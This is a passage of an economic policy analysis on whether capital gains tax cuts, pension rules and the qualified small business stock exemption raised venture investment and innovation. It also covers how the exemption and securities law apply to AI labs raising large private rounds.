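*Venture Capital and Capital Gains Taxation* (Poterba, 1989) showed that most of the new money in the boom did not come from people who paid capital gains tax. This is evidence against the idea that lower taxes caused the boom by making investors keener. Individuals supplied only 12% of new commitments to independent funds in 1987. Untaxed pension funds and non-profit institutions supplied 49%, and insurers, other corporations and foreigners supplied the rest.

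Poterba then estimated how large the industry would have been without the 1978 tax cut. Individuals held $776 million of the industry's capital in 1977 and $4.26 billion in 1987, when the total was $29 billion. If their holdings had stayed at the 1977 level, the industry would have been about $3.5 billion, or 12%, smaller. The calculation assumes that nobody else would have invested less, so it leaves out any effect of the tax on founders.

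The small share held by individuals may itself have been a result of the tax, as the economist Henry Aaron suggested to Poterba. Individuals also mattered more outside the venture funds. In a study of technology start-ups in New England from 1975 to 1986, private individuals supplied 21% of the equity and were most important in the early stages.

The growth in each group's investment also supports Poterba's argument, although pension funds do not account for most of the boom either. Applying the table's shares to total commitments suggests that pension funds supplied about a third of the increase between 1978 and 1983, and individuals about a fifth. Nearly half came from corporations, insurers, endowments and foreign investors. The individual capital gains tax did not apply to these investors, and the pension ruling did not directly cover them, though it may have reassured endowments. Something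 else must have attracted them, most likely the expectation that start-ups would be more profitable.

Poterba also compared the United States with Canada. From 1976 to 1986, the pool of American venture capital grew by 17.1% a year after inflation, to 4.85 times its original size, while Canada's grew by 5.7% a year, to 1.75 times its original size. After the United States raised its capital gains rate, American commitments rose by 6% between 1986 and 1987, while Britain's nearly doubled and Canada's rose from $209 million to $800 million.

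Poterba thought the comparison gave some support for a tax effect, but noted that the foreign industries may have been maturing. The United States also changed its pension rules as well as its taxes between 1976 and 1986, so its faster growth in that decade can't show which change was responsible. The later slowdown is better evidence about tax, but it covers only a year or two.

### How tax might have acted through founders

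Poterba thought that taxes were more likely to affect venture activity through founders and early employees than through investors. If *g* is the tax rate on capital gains and *w* the rate on wages, the incentive to start a company instead of taking a job depends on the ratio (1 − *g*)/(1 − *w*). A change in the wage tax can therefore matter as much as a change in the capital gains tax.

In 1986 the top tax rates were 20% on capital gains and 50% on ordinary income, so a person taxed at those rates kept 80 cents of each extra dollar of gains and 50 cents of each extra dollar of salary, a ratio of 1.6. By 1988 the 1986 tax reform had made the two rates equal, which lowered the ratio to 1. Because the reform raised the tax on gains and also cut the tax on salaries, it reduced the relative reward for founding a company by much more than the rise in the capital gains rate alone would have.

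Two things weaken the incentive. First, founders owe tax on a gain only when they sell. Poterba calculated that raising the rate from 20% to 28% would raise the effective yearly rate by only about four percentage points for a founder who expected a 15% real return and sold after ten years. Second, managers may also receive shares if they work for an existing company, and about a third of senior managers at the thousand largest American firms received stock options in 1987. Poterba did not estimate how many more people would start companies if the tax fell.

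The Congressional Research Service looked for an effect of capital gains taxes in the history of venture investment and did not find one. In 1986, Congress raised capital gains rates beginning in 1987, so anyone starting a fund or company in 1986 could expect to pay the higher rates. Venture capital still rose from 0.33% of American investment in 1985 to 0.46% in 1986 and 0.56% in 1987. The part supplied by individuals also rose.

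Venture capital then fell to 0.17% of investment in 1991. A delayed response by founders could explain the fall, but so could the stock market crash of October 1987 and the recession that began in 1990. Venture capital's share nearly doubled in 1992, after the value of venture-backed companies going public had more than tripled in a year. The top rates on gains and income did not change, so the stock market explains the recovery better than tax does.

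### Estimating the size of each effect

Gompers and Lerner tried to separate the effect of the pension ruling from the effects of tax and the economy. They used a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured influences constant. They modeled the logarithm of venture capital commitments in each year from 1972 to 1994. The influences were the top capital gains rate, the previous year's economic growth, returns on shares and Treasury bills, the value of venture-backed companies that had gone public the year before, and whether the year came after 1978.

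The last variable, which represents the pension ruling, equals 1 in every year after 1978 and 0 in earlier years. Its coefficient is 2.17. Because the outcome is the logarithm of commitments, this means that commitments after 1978 were about nine times (*e*^2.17) what the other variables would predict without the change. The *t*-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), is 3.05. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as statistically significant.

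The coefficient on the capital gains rate is −3.84, with a *t*-statistic of −1.66. A ten-point cut in the rate would therefore raise commitments by about 47% (*e*^0.384 ≈ 1.47), and the cut from 35% to 20% would raise them by about 78%. Both effects are far smaller than the ninefold rise estimated for the pension ruling. Each extra percentage point of economic growth raised the next year's commitments by about 14%.

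The regression has only 22 annual observations, so its estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range for a ten-point tax cut runs from a 10% fall in commitments to a 140% rise, and the range for the pension ruling runs from a doubling to a fortyfold increase. Gompers and Lerner's figures are therefore much better evidence that something increased venture capital after 1978 than of how much any one policy contributed.

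Gompers and Lerner next ran the regression separately for each type of investor, to find out whether taxes affected venture funding through investors or through founders. If a tax cut only makes individuals more willing to invest, untaxed pension funds have no reason to put in more money. But every type of investor has a reason to invest more if the cut brings more good founders to the market.

The results favour the explanation that tax cuts drove the boom through founders rather than investors. A ten-percentage-point tax cut was associated with about 31% more money from pension funds and 28% more from individuals. Only the pension fund estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Individuals did not show the extra response one would expect if their own tax bills were driving the boom.

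The pattern was reversed for the pension ruling. Its coefficient was 2.45 for pension funds and 0.63 for individuals, a significant difference. This fits a rule that applied only to pension managers, and it is the strongest evidence that the ruling increased the supply of money. But the breakdown by investor begins in 1978, so the comparison has only one year before the change. If pension commitments were unusually low that year for some other reason, the estimate would be too high.

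The economist Margaret Blair, who commented on the paper when it appeared, noted that nearly all venture investment in the data came after 1978, so any variable that separates the early years from the later ones will look important. Such a variable could reflect the pension ruling or anything else that changed around then. She pointed out that mergers, takeovers and corporate restructuring also took off in the same period, for reasons economists did not fully understand.

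The top capital gains rate was at or near 35% in all the early years and lower in every later one, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of the 1978 tax cut from that of the pension ruling. Its estimate of the tax effect therefore depends mostly on the smaller changes that followed. The Congressional Research Service questioned how Gompers and Lerner measured those changes. For 1986 they used the current 20% rate, even though investors knew a higher one was coming. For 1994 they used a new, lower rate for certain small-company shares that many investors and founders could not claim. Both choices would make the tax appear more important.

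### Evidence from states and venture firms

To get more observations, Gompers and Lerner compared venture investment across the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1976 to 1994. Investment per resident was about three times as high after 1978 as the other variables would predict. A ten-percentage-point cut in the federal capital gains rate was associated with about 41% more investment, and this time the result was highly statistically significant. A state with 10% more academic research spending per resident had about 8% more venture investment, and industrial research had a smaller effect.

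The extra observations from adding states help less than they seem to, because the federal tax rate is the same in every state in a given year. Blair warned that the method therefore makes the federal result look more certain than it is. State capital gains rates differ, so they offer a better test. Their estimated effect was negative and similar in size, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

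Gentry (2010), in *Capital Gains Taxation and Entrepreneurship*, repeated the analysis with data from 1969 to 2007. In one version he controlled for anything that affected all the states in a given year, such as the pension ruling or a national boom. This removes the problem with the federal rate and relies on differences between states. With that control, a one-point rise in a state's capital gains rate went with 14.6% less venture investment, compared with 5.4% less without it.

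These estimates, which Gentry called preliminary, support the view that tax matters, but they are hard to apply to the whole country. The larger estimate, taken literally, means that a seven-point tax increase would eliminate venture capital, which is not plausible. A lower tax in one state may also attract founders and investors from another, which helps that state but may not change the national total.

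In Gompers and Lerner's data, individual venture firms raised larger funds when capital gains rates were lower, as they might if founders were starting more good companies to back. The tax rate had no clear effect on whether a firm raised a fund in a given year. Firms were more likely to raise funds specialising in young companies after the pension ruling, perhaps because pension managers no longer had to worry about the risk of each fund by itself.

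Thomas Hellmann, the paper's other discussant, doubted that founders think much about capital gains tax. Their gains are uncertain and years away, and at least one presidential election will take place before they sell. Hellmann had heard entrepreneurs complain about the tax, but only after they had succeeded. He had never met one who gave up a promising idea because of it, and he thought its effect on the decision to start a company was "of tertiary importance at best".

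Hellmann also objected that Gompers and Lerner had inferred the role of founders by ruling out investors, without measuring it directly. He suggested two other reasons why taxed and untaxed investors behaved alike. Places in good venture funds were hard to get, so investors may have accepted whatever share a fund offered. Individuals might also have copied the pension funds. In either case, the two groups' commitments would move together even if founders ignored taxes.

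Gompers and Lerner replied that their national, state and firm results all indicated that policies to encourage founders and innovation work better than policies to increase the supply of money. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three sets of results depend on the same few changes in federal policy. The conclusion is also in tension with their largest estimate, which is for a pension ruling that increased the supply of money.

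One explanation that reconciles the two is that the ruling removed an unusual barrier. Pension funds had a great deal of money but almost none in venture capital, so allowing them to invest had a large effect. Once they could invest freely, the number of good companies became the main limit on investment. As Blair observed, policymakers can benefit from this kind of change only once. A capital gains cut can be repeated, but the evidence that it raises venture investment is weaker, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

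### Whether the money produced innovation

Promising technology may attract venture capital, in which case some of the inventions that follow an increase in funding would have appeared anyway. Poterba cited a 1985 Congressional Budget Office argument that several high-technology industries had begun to grow before the 1978 tax cut. Gompers and Lerner thought that technology was not the main cause of the early boom, because American patents did not rise sharply until the late 1980s. That is weak evidence, since a new technology can attract investors years before it leads to patents.

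In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000), Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner used the pension ruling to test whether venture capital causes innovation. They studied patents in 20 American manufacturing industries over about three decades. The ruling gave venture funds more money for reasons unrelated to any industry's technology. Industries that already attracted a lot of venture capital should have received more of the new money than others. If venture capital causes innovation, patents should also have risen more in those industries.

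Kortum and Lerner estimated that venture capital may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovation from 1983 to 1992, though it averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research. If so, a dollar of venture capital produced roughly three times as much innovation as a dollar of ordinary corporate research.

One weakness of this method is that industries such as computing and drugs attracted venture investors before 1979 because they looked promising, so they might have outpaced other industries in the 1980s without any extra money. Kortum and Lerner tried to correct for this by accounting for each industry's research spending, which should also rise when its prospects improve. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a start-up may patent an invention that a large company would keep secret. In a sample of Massachusetts firms, Kortum and Lerner found that other inventors cited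 the patents of venture-backed firms more often, so those firms were not simply patenting trivial ideas.

Later studies disagree about how much of the link between venture investment and innovation is causal. Masayuki Hirukawa and Masako Ueda (2011) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing industries often came before a rise in venture investment, but they found little sign that venture investment led to faster productivity growth. This suggests that investors were following innovation at least part of the time.

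Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend (2016) found clearer evidence of cause and effect, though it concerns investors' involvement more than their money. They studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between a venture firm and a company it had already backed. After a route opened, the company produced more patents and was more likely to go public. The airline had not chosen the route because of the company's prospects, so the most likely explanation is that investors visited more often and gave more help.

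The effect of extra money also depends on which companies receive it. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared start-ups that first raised venture capital during booms with those that first raised it in quieter times. The boom-time companies were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more when they listed and had more influential patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money lets investors try riskier and more novel ideas. A policy that reduced venture funding might therefore prevent many failures and a few unusually important successes.

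## Whether tax exemptions for start-up shares raise investment

The exemption for qualified small business stock (QSBS) is easier to study than a general cut in capital gains tax because it covers only some start-ups. After Congress made the exemption complete in 2010, eligible start-ups raised about 12% more per funding round. The evidence that this money produced more successful companies is much weaker. Most of the tax saving went to people with incomes above $1 million.

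### From a half exemption to a full one

After the 1986 tax reform raised the top capital gains rate to 28%, some feared that investors would stop backing new companies. In 1993, Congress exempted half the gain on shares that an investor bought from a small corporation and held for at least five years, according to *Quantifying the 100% Exclusion of Capital Gains on Small Business Stock* by the Treasury economists Abdulrauf, Auten and colleagues (2025). Congress intended the exemption partly as a substitute for the general rate cut that others wanted. Taxing half the gain at 28% made the effective rate 14%.

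The exemption soon lost most of its value. Congress cut the top rate on other long-term gains to 20% in 1997 and 15% in 2003, but kept the 28% rate on the taxable half of a QSBS gain. Many people with large gains also owed the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that takes back part of some tax breaks. They paid 19.88% on QSBS gains after 1997 and 14.98% after 2003, so the exemption saved them only 0.12 percentage points at first and 0.02 later.

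Congress raised the exempt portion of the gain to 75% in 2009. For shares issued after 27 September 2010, it exempted the whole gain, including from the alternative minimum tax. The full exemption lapsed and returned several times before Congress made it permanent in 2015. The top rate on other gains rose to 23.8% in 2013, which made the exemption more valuable.

The July 2025 tax law made the exemption more generous again and also widened companies' deductions for research and equipment. For shares acquired after 4 July 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, an owner can exempt 50% of the gain after three years, 75% after four and 100% after five. The taxable part is still taxed at 28%, so the effective rate on the whole gain is 14% after three years and 7% after four, before the 3.8% investment tax. Each owner can exempt up to $15 million of gain per company (previously $10 million), or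 ten times what the shares cost if that is more.

A company with gross assets of up to $75 million can now issue qualifying shares. The limit had been $50 million since 1993, and the venture industry had asked Congress to double it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Private Equity and Venture Capital Fund Investment in Qualified Small Business Stock*. Both the $15 million and the $75 million limits will rise with inflation from 2027.

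### What three shareholders would save

The company must be an American corporation that pays corporate tax and uses at least 80% of its assets in an active business. Congress excluded several fields, including health, law, engineering and financial services, as well as farms and hotels. Unlike some British venture reliefs, the exemption does not favour particular technologies among eligible businesses. Tern, the hypothetical company from earlier, would probably qualify because it sells software rather than engineering services.

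Corporations can't claim the exemption, but individuals who invest through a venture fund can. The fund's managers can also claim it on the share of the exempt gain they receive as carried interest.

The table assumes that each person bought qualifying shares after July 2025, held them for five years and would otherwise pay 23.8%.

| Shareholder | Gain | Exempt gain | Tax without exemption | Tax with exemption |
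|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who paid almost nothing | $1 billion | $15 million | $238 million | $234.4 million |
| Employee who paid almost nothing | $10 million | $10 million | $2.4 million | none |
| Seed investor who paid $20 million | $200 million | $200 million | $47.6 million | none |

The exemption saves a founder who makes a billion dollars $3.6 million, or 1.5% of the tax bill. Someone confident of making that much would hardly notice the saving, but few founders are that confident. A person who expects to make $10 million if all goes well would pay no tax on it, so the exemption most encourages people who expect moderate success.

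The employee is less certain to get the exemption than the table suggests. Her five-year holding period starts when she acquires the shares, not when the company grants her the options. She must therefore have bought them years before the sale, while the company was still small enough to issue qualifying shares. Tern's employees, who exercised their options on the day of the sale, would save nothing.

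The seed investor saves 13 times as much as the founder because her limit is ten times the amount she invested. She put in $20 million, so she can gain $200 million before she owes any federal tax. If her gain had been $1 billion, she would still have exempted $200 million of it.

### Founders and later investors in AI labs

The asset test applies when a company issues shares, not when the owner sells them. Shares that qualify at the start keep their status however large the company grows. Viswanathan (2020), in *The Qualified Small Business Stock Exclusion*, points out that even a company valued at billions could pass, because the test does not depend on what investors think the company is worth. It counts cash plus the tax value of other property. Software that a company wrote itself may add little or nothing to that total, and chips that the company has already deducted in full add nothing.

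Cash from a new funding round counts toward the limit. Tern would pass after its rounds of $3 million and $12 million, but would fail as soon as it received the money from its $130 million round. An AI lab that needs hundreds of millions of dollars for compute can therefore issue qualifying shares to its founders and first employees, but not from its first large round onward.

Anthropic roughly fits this pattern. It is a public benefit corporation, which can issue qualifying shares. Its first large round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million when the limit was still $50 million. Founders who bought shares before the round may well qualify for the exemption. Investors in the round probably don't, unless the company issued some of their shares before the total passed the limit.

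OpenAI has probably never issued qualifying shares. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell, and from 2019 it took investors' money through a partnership, whose interests are not corporate stock. When its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it was far too large to issue them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, announced a first round of about $2 billion in 2025, so its founders might qualify for the exemption but its investors almost certainly would not. These are inferences from each lab's legal form and the size of its rounds, since companies do not have to certify to the tax authority or shareholders that their shares qualify.

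The exemption can therefore influence whether someone leaves a salaried job to start or join a lab, but it does almost nothing to lower the cost of raising the billions the lab needs later. Even for founders the benefit is modest. Shares bought in 2021 fall under the old $10 million limit on exempt gains, so an owner who paid almost nothing for them saves at most $2.4 million in tax.

### How the 2010 exemption affected funding

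Edwards and Todtenhaupt (2020), in *Capital gains taxation and funding for start-ups*, tested the full exemption by comparing start-ups in eligible and excluded industries. Both groups faced the same economy after 2010, but shareholders of start-ups in excluded fields, such as finance and health, did not get the tax break. If the exemption increased investment, funding should have grown more for eligible companies than for excluded ones.

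An earlier draft, Edwards and Todtenhaupt's *Capital Gains Taxation and Funding for Start-Ups* (2018), explains the method. It covers 13,593 American start-ups that raised $219 billion between 2005 and 2016, with data from Crunchbase, an online record of start-up funding. In simplified form, the regression is:

*ln(R) = β₁P + β₂(P × E) + controls*

*R* is the amount a company raised in a round. *P* equals 1 if the round came after the exemption took effect, and *E* equals 1 if the company was in an eligible industry. The coefficient *β₂* measures how much more funding grew for eligible companies than for excluded ones. The controls include a separate baseline for each company, so the estimate comes from companies that raised money both before and after the change. These baselines keep a lasting difference in quality between two groups from being mistaken for an effect of the exemption.

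In their draft, Edwards and Todtenhaupt estimated that the exemption raised the amount invested per round by 10.3%. Their estimate in the published paper is about 12%. An eligible company's average round was $7 million, so 12% is roughly $840,000, enough to pay a few engineers for a year. In the draft, the increase was 13.3% among companies that official filings confirmed were corporations. They found no effect for companies with one founder, and suspected that lone founders were too busy, or knew too little about tax, to meet the exemption's conditions.

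The published paper also estimates that investors kept about a third of the tax benefit. The rest presumably went to start-ups and their founders through higher share prices. An investor who expects to keep the whole gain instead of 76% of it can pay more for the same stake and still earn a higher after-tax return.

This is better evidence than the national studies of the 1980s, but it has limits. The comparison is valid only if, without the exemption, rounds in eligible and excluded industries would have grown at the same rate. The sample omits rounds above $50 million, so it can't show how the exemption affects the largest AI financings. It also omits companies that raised money only once. The outcome measured is the size of a round, not the number of start-ups that received funding.

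Another study partly fills that last gap. Abdulrauf and colleagues report that Jun Chen and Joan Farre-Mensa (2023) compared eligible and excluded industries and found that, after 2010, more companies started in the eligible ones, start-up employment rose, and young companies were better able to raise a first round of venture capital. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the exemption had no effect on investment, though both rely on the same change in the law and a similar comparison.

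Critics of the exemption cite California, which abolished its own version in 2013 and taxes gains at up to 13.3%. *Quite Some BS* (Austin and Johnson, 2025) notes that Californian companies still attract more venture capital than those in all other states combined. Austin and Johnson work for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favours higher taxes on the wealthy. California's lead shows that a state can attract plenty of venture capital without its own exemption, but the state was dominant long before 2013 and its investors still receive the federal tax break. It might have attracted even more money if it had kept the state exemption too.

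### Taxes and the work of fund managers

Earlier debate was mostly about whether capital gains tax affects investors or founders. *Capital Gains Tax, Venture Capital and Innovation in Start-ups* (Dimitrova and Eswar, 2022) studies fund managers, who pay the tax on their carried interest even when their investors are exempt.

Dimitrova and Eswar followed 5,102 venture-backed start-ups as states changed their capital gains rates at different times. If a start-up in Texas has a lead investor in New York and New York raises its rate, the investor keeps less of any profit but the founder's tax does not change. By including the tax changes in both states, they could separate the effect on fund managers from the effect on founders.

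When the managers' tax rate rose, the start-ups they backed produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The estimated elasticity was between −0.45 and −0.75, so if the combined federal and state rate rose by a tenth, from 25% to 27.5%, patents would fall by roughly 4.5% to 7.5%.

The managers also invested less, backed fewer companies and wrote more of them off. Companies with the same investor exchanged fewer innovations, which Dimitrova and Eswar take as a sign that managers put less effort into connecting them. This fits the study of airline routes described earlier, in which companies did better once their investors could visit more easily.

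The results held when Dimitrova and Eswar left out California and Massachusetts, and patenting had not begun to diverge before the tax changes. But the changes were small, averaging 0.69 percentage points for increases and 0.41 for cuts. It is a little surprising that managers would respond noticeably to such a small difference in profits that might be years away. Applying the estimate to a ten-point federal increase would also extrapolate far beyond the data. AI companies that keep their methods secret or publish them may advance the technology without filing many patents.

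### Why more money need not produce more successful companies

Many American states offer angel tax credits, which take a percentage of an investment off the investor's state tax bill soon after she invests. The QSBS exemption, by contrast, helps her only if the company succeeds. *Investor Tax Credits and Entrepreneurship*, by Denes and colleagues, compared states that introduced these credits at different times and found that the credits increased angel investment but had no significant effect on entrepreneurial activity.

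One explanation is that subsidised money replaced other money. If an angel investor with a tax credit provides $1 million that a founder would otherwise have raised from a venture fund or her family, recorded angel investment rises by $1 million, but the company's budget and activities stay the same.

Extra money can also raise the price of start-up shares. If an investor pays $1.2 million for a stake that would otherwise have cost $1 million, the company has $200,000 more to spend. But it might have paid for the most useful experiments without that extra money.

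Companies that get funding only because of a tax exemption may be weaker than those that would have been funded anyway. Bock and Watzinger (2017) examined 76,852 funding rounds in 32 countries from 2000 to 2012. Where capital gains taxes were higher, investors financed fewer start-ups and were less likely to provide follow-up money, but the start-ups they financed were more likely to succeed. This is consistent with investors dropping their least promising projects first. Suppose a tax cut increases the number of funded start-ups from 100 to 112. If a tenth of the original group succeeds but only one in 50 of the additional companies does, the number of successes rises from 10 to about 10.2.

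That calculation could mislead if one of the additional companies became extremely valuable. In the venture deals that Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues studied, 84% of founders received nothing when their company was sold or closed, and the top 2% received 80% of the value. A policy could therefore have almost no effect on the number of successful companies and still matter a great deal if it led to one more company like Google. Such companies are too rare for studies of averages to rule this out.

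The same skew makes experienced investors less sensitive to tax. An investor who thinks a start-up has a 1% chance of a huge payoff could raise her estimate to 1.3% after one good meeting. That would increase her expected gain by about as much as abolishing a 23.8% tax on it. She can't judge the odds anywhere near that precisely, so her opinion of the company is likely to matter more than the tax rate.

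An exemption for gains is worth nothing to the 84% of founders who have no gain, so it does little to reassure someone afraid of failing. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, the more risk-averse founders preferred a system that taxed gains every year and refunded tax when the company's value fell, even though it left them with a smaller stake. Under such a system, 47% of founders would receive something, up from 16%.

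### The cost and the beneficiaries

Nobody knew how much gain the exemption covered until Abdulrauf and colleagues searched electronic tax returns from 2012 to 2022. They found $152 billion of exempt gains, about 1.5% of all net capital gains in those years. The annual amount rose from $1.3 billion in 2012 to $51.1 billion in 2021, then fell in 2022. At a 23.8% rate, the tax on these gains would have been about $36 billion if the owners had sold the same shares anyway. The true total of exempt gains is somewhat higher, since the data omit paper returns and mislabelled claims.

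The median individual claim in a year was $2,810, but people who exempted more than $1 million over the whole period accounted for 90% of the gains. The Treasury found that people with average incomes above $1 million made 26% of the claims and received nearly 75% of the benefit. Austin and Johnson put the figure at 94% using the same data because they count the exempt gain as income. Their measure includes a founder who lived on a modest salary for years and then sold her shares for $5 million, whereas the Treasury's places her in a lower income group.

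Tax returns do not show how much of the benefit went to AI companies. Abdulrauf and colleagues could see who sold the shares but not which industry the issuing companies were in, and they list the industry breakdown as a question for further research.

Before the 2025 expansion, estimates of the exemption's ten-year cost ranged from the Treasury's $44.6 billion to the Yale Budget Lab's $81.5 billion, according to Equitable Growth. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that the expansion will add $3.5 billion a year to the cost by 2031, according to Austin and Johnson. States that copy the federal exemption also lose revenue. ITEP's *Updated Estimates*, published in November 2026, puts the loss at $4.1 billion over five years for 33 states and the District of Columbia. Ten states now disallow or limit the exemption, twice as many as a year earlier.

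The exemption is expensive relative to the investment it adds because it also covers people who would have invested without it. Suppose taxed individuals would put $100 million into start-ups without the exemption and $112 million with it. If the shares double in value, the government gives up $23.8 million of tax on the original $100 million for $12 million of extra investment. It loses that revenue years later, and the public may benefit from inventions that the investors don't profit from. But a direct grant of $12 million would cost less if officials could choose equally good companies, which would be difficult.

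Edwards and Todtenhaupt estimated in a draft that the 2010 change had generated $8.43 billion of extra funding, more than the $5.1 billion that the tax cut was officially forecast to cost over ten years. But the forecast came from 2011, before Congress made the full exemption permanent, and the gains that people later claimed as exempt suggest a much higher cost.

### Family trusts and the Treasury's plans

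The $15 million limit applies to each taxpayer, and a person who receives qualifying shares as a gift gets a separate limit. Some trusts also count as separate taxpayers. A founder can therefore raise the total exemption by giving shares away, which tax advisers call stacking. In an example from Venable's *QSBS Stacking in the Crosshairs?*, a founder gives shares to a trust for each of three children. The four taxpayers can exempt $60 million between them, which saves up to $14.3 million at a 23.8% tax rate.

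The founder could also add a trust for each pair of children and another for all three, making seven trusts and bringing the total exemption to $120 million. *Fixing the QSBS Stacking Problem* (Polsky and Yale, 2026) describes a proposed scheme in which two unmarried, childless brothers would give shares to 18 trusts and exempt $300 million. Stacking may help explain why trusts and other entities claimed $8.9 billion of exempt gains in 2021, up from $0.14 billion in 2012.

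On 20 May 2026 Kenneth Kies, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, warned a meeting of tax advisers, "We don't like stacking, OK?" He particularly objected to trusts with overlapping groups of children. Bloomberg Law's *Popular Silicon Valley Tax Strategy Gets Warning From Treasury* (2026) reported that the department was working on guidance. The department had not settled the matter by September, when Polsky and Yale called for new regulations.

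The Treasury's legal authority to limit abusive trusts is disputed. One rule lets the tax authority treat several trusts as one if they have substantially the same beneficiaries and exist mainly to avoid tax, but Venable points out that this rule applies to a different part of the tax code from the exemption. The exemption's statute requires the Treasury to write regulations that prevent people from avoiding its purposes, and Polsky and Yale think this is enough to justify a limit.

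Defenders of stacking reply that Congress explicitly allowed owners to give qualifying shares away. It kept that rule through three decades of amendments, including the 2025 expansion, and never limited the number of trusts. Venable, which advises clients on these arrangements, regards a trust for each child as ordinary planning but concedes that the Treasury may have a case against overlapping trusts whose only purpose is to multiply the exemption. Polsky and Yale agree that well-designed stacking appears safe under current law, but they would prefer Congress to repeal or redesign the exemption.

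Restricting stacking would probably reduce investment less than cutting the basic exemption would. A founder needs a second trust only if she expects a gain well above $15 million, and she can wait to set one up until her company is doing well. By then the tax saving can no longer affect her decision to start the company.

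## How securities law lets AI companies raise billions before listing

The QSBS exemption ends at a lab's first large funding round, but securities law does not limit how much the lab can raise in later rounds. According to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion as private companies by 30 June 2026. Both raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised that month in its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, which was the largest IPO at the time.

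A generation ago, companies usually listed long before they needed to raise billions of dollars. Congress has since made it much easier to stay private. For frontier AI labs, this has probably affected when they list, who owns them and what they disclose more than how much money they can raise.

### The rules behind a private round

Tern would probably sell its shares under Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which lets a private company raise an unlimited amount from accredited investors. Institutions generally qualify, as does a person with an income above $200,000, a couple with more than $300,000, or anyone worth over $1 million excluding their main home. The company files a short notice, Form D, with the SEC and does not have to publish its accounts.

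The SEC adopted Rule 506 in 1982, but state law made it awkward to use because a company had to comply with the securities statutes, known as blue-sky laws, of every state where one of its investors lived. In 1996 Congress passed the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, which exempted Rule 506 sales from state registration. States can still prosecute fraud and require a notice filing and a fee.

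The 1996 law also helped the funds that back start-ups. An investment fund normally has to register with the SEC, as mutual funds do, disclose its holdings and limit its borrowing. Before then, venture funds avoided this by having no more than 100 investors. The law let funds exceed that limit without registering if all their investors were "qualified purchasers", meaning individuals with at least $5 million in investments or institutions with at least $25 million.

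Until 2012, a company also had to report publicly once 500 people held its shares, even if it had never listed. Google told investors in 2004 that this requirement had hastened its IPO, and Facebook was approaching the limit before it listed in May 2012. That April, Congress raised the threshold to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. It also stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay, so a lab can now give shares to thousands of staff without having to publish its accounts.

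### The 1996 law and the fall in listings

The number of listed American companies has fallen from over 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000, according to Columbia Business School. Among venture-backed companies, 26% of those that first raised money in 1994 went public, compared with 2% to 3% of those that first raised money in 2000 or later, according to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020).

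In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018) argue that the 1996 law contributed to the fall by increasing the supply of private money. Filings under Rule 506, which the law exempted from state review, rose by 37% in the year after it passed, while filings under two similar rules that still required state review did not rise similarly.

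Ewens and Farre-Mensa then used data from 1994 to 1998 to compare late-stage start-ups, which were raising at least their third major round, with early-stage ones. Easier securities sales across state lines should have helped late-stage companies more, because they need more money from investors in more places, while an early-stage company can often raise a few million dollars locally.

After the law passed, late-stage rounds became more likely than before, relative to early-stage rounds, to include an out-of-state investor (by 4.5 percentage points) and to rank in the top quarter by size (by 6.2 points). Funds specialising in late-stage companies grew by 43% relative to early-stage funds, and American funds grew faster than those in Canada, Germany and Britain.

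The internet boom began at about the same time and could have produced similar results. But the estimates barely changed when Ewens and Farre-Mensa left out information technology companies. They also found no effect when they pretended the law had passed one or two years earlier.

Their most convincing test compared states that had already coordinated their blue-sky laws, where the 1996 law changed less for companies, with states that had not. The increase in out-of-state investors came from the second group, as one would expect if the law caused it. The coordinated states showed no detectable change, and they included California and Massachusetts, the main centres of venture capital. This gives little reason to think that overriding state law made much difference to AI labs in San Francisco, although those labs may have benefited from larger funds.

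The connection to listings is less certain. Ewens and Farre-Mensa looked at start-ups that raised more than $150 million within seven years of their first round. Of those that began before 1997, 83% went public within those seven years, compared with 42% of those that began later. Among start-ups with over 200 employees, the share that went public fell from 87% to 29%. Late-stage companies together raised an average of $20.4 billion a year privately in 2012-2016, up from $1 billion in 1992-1996.

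These figures show that private money replaced much of what companies used to raise by listing, but many other things changed over those two decades. The stronger evidence covers only about two years after the law and measures private fundraising, not listings. In 2018 Ewens and Farre-Mensa described deregulation, and the 1996 law in particular, as a "key driver" of the decline in listings, but in a later version of their paper they call the law "one of a number of factors".

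Companies may stay private because they can't list or because their founders don't want to. Founders often prefer to keep control, whereas venture funds need to sell their holdings. In states where public pension funds were large and inclined to invest locally, venture capital was more plentiful and founders kept more of their shares. Their companies were less likely to have listed or been acquired seven years later. This suggests that founders keep their companies private when they have the bargaining power, but local pension money might also have helped fund later private rounds.

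The rising cost of regulation, which many people blame for the decline in listings, explains only a small part of it, according to *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024). The paper studied companies that kept the value of their publicly traded shares just below the levels at which extra rules applied. From this it estimated that regulation costs a median listed company a substantial 4.1% of its market value. Listings had also begun to fall several years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting rules and receives much of the blame.

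Another explanation is that small companies now do better by selling themselves to large ones, which can bring a new product to market faster. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, gives a version of this in which tougher competition makes it harder to survive as an independent listed company. In Ewens and Farre-Mensa's data, however, the proportion of start-ups that were acquired stayed roughly flat, while more remained private and independent.

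### Giant rounds, pooled vehicles and staff sales

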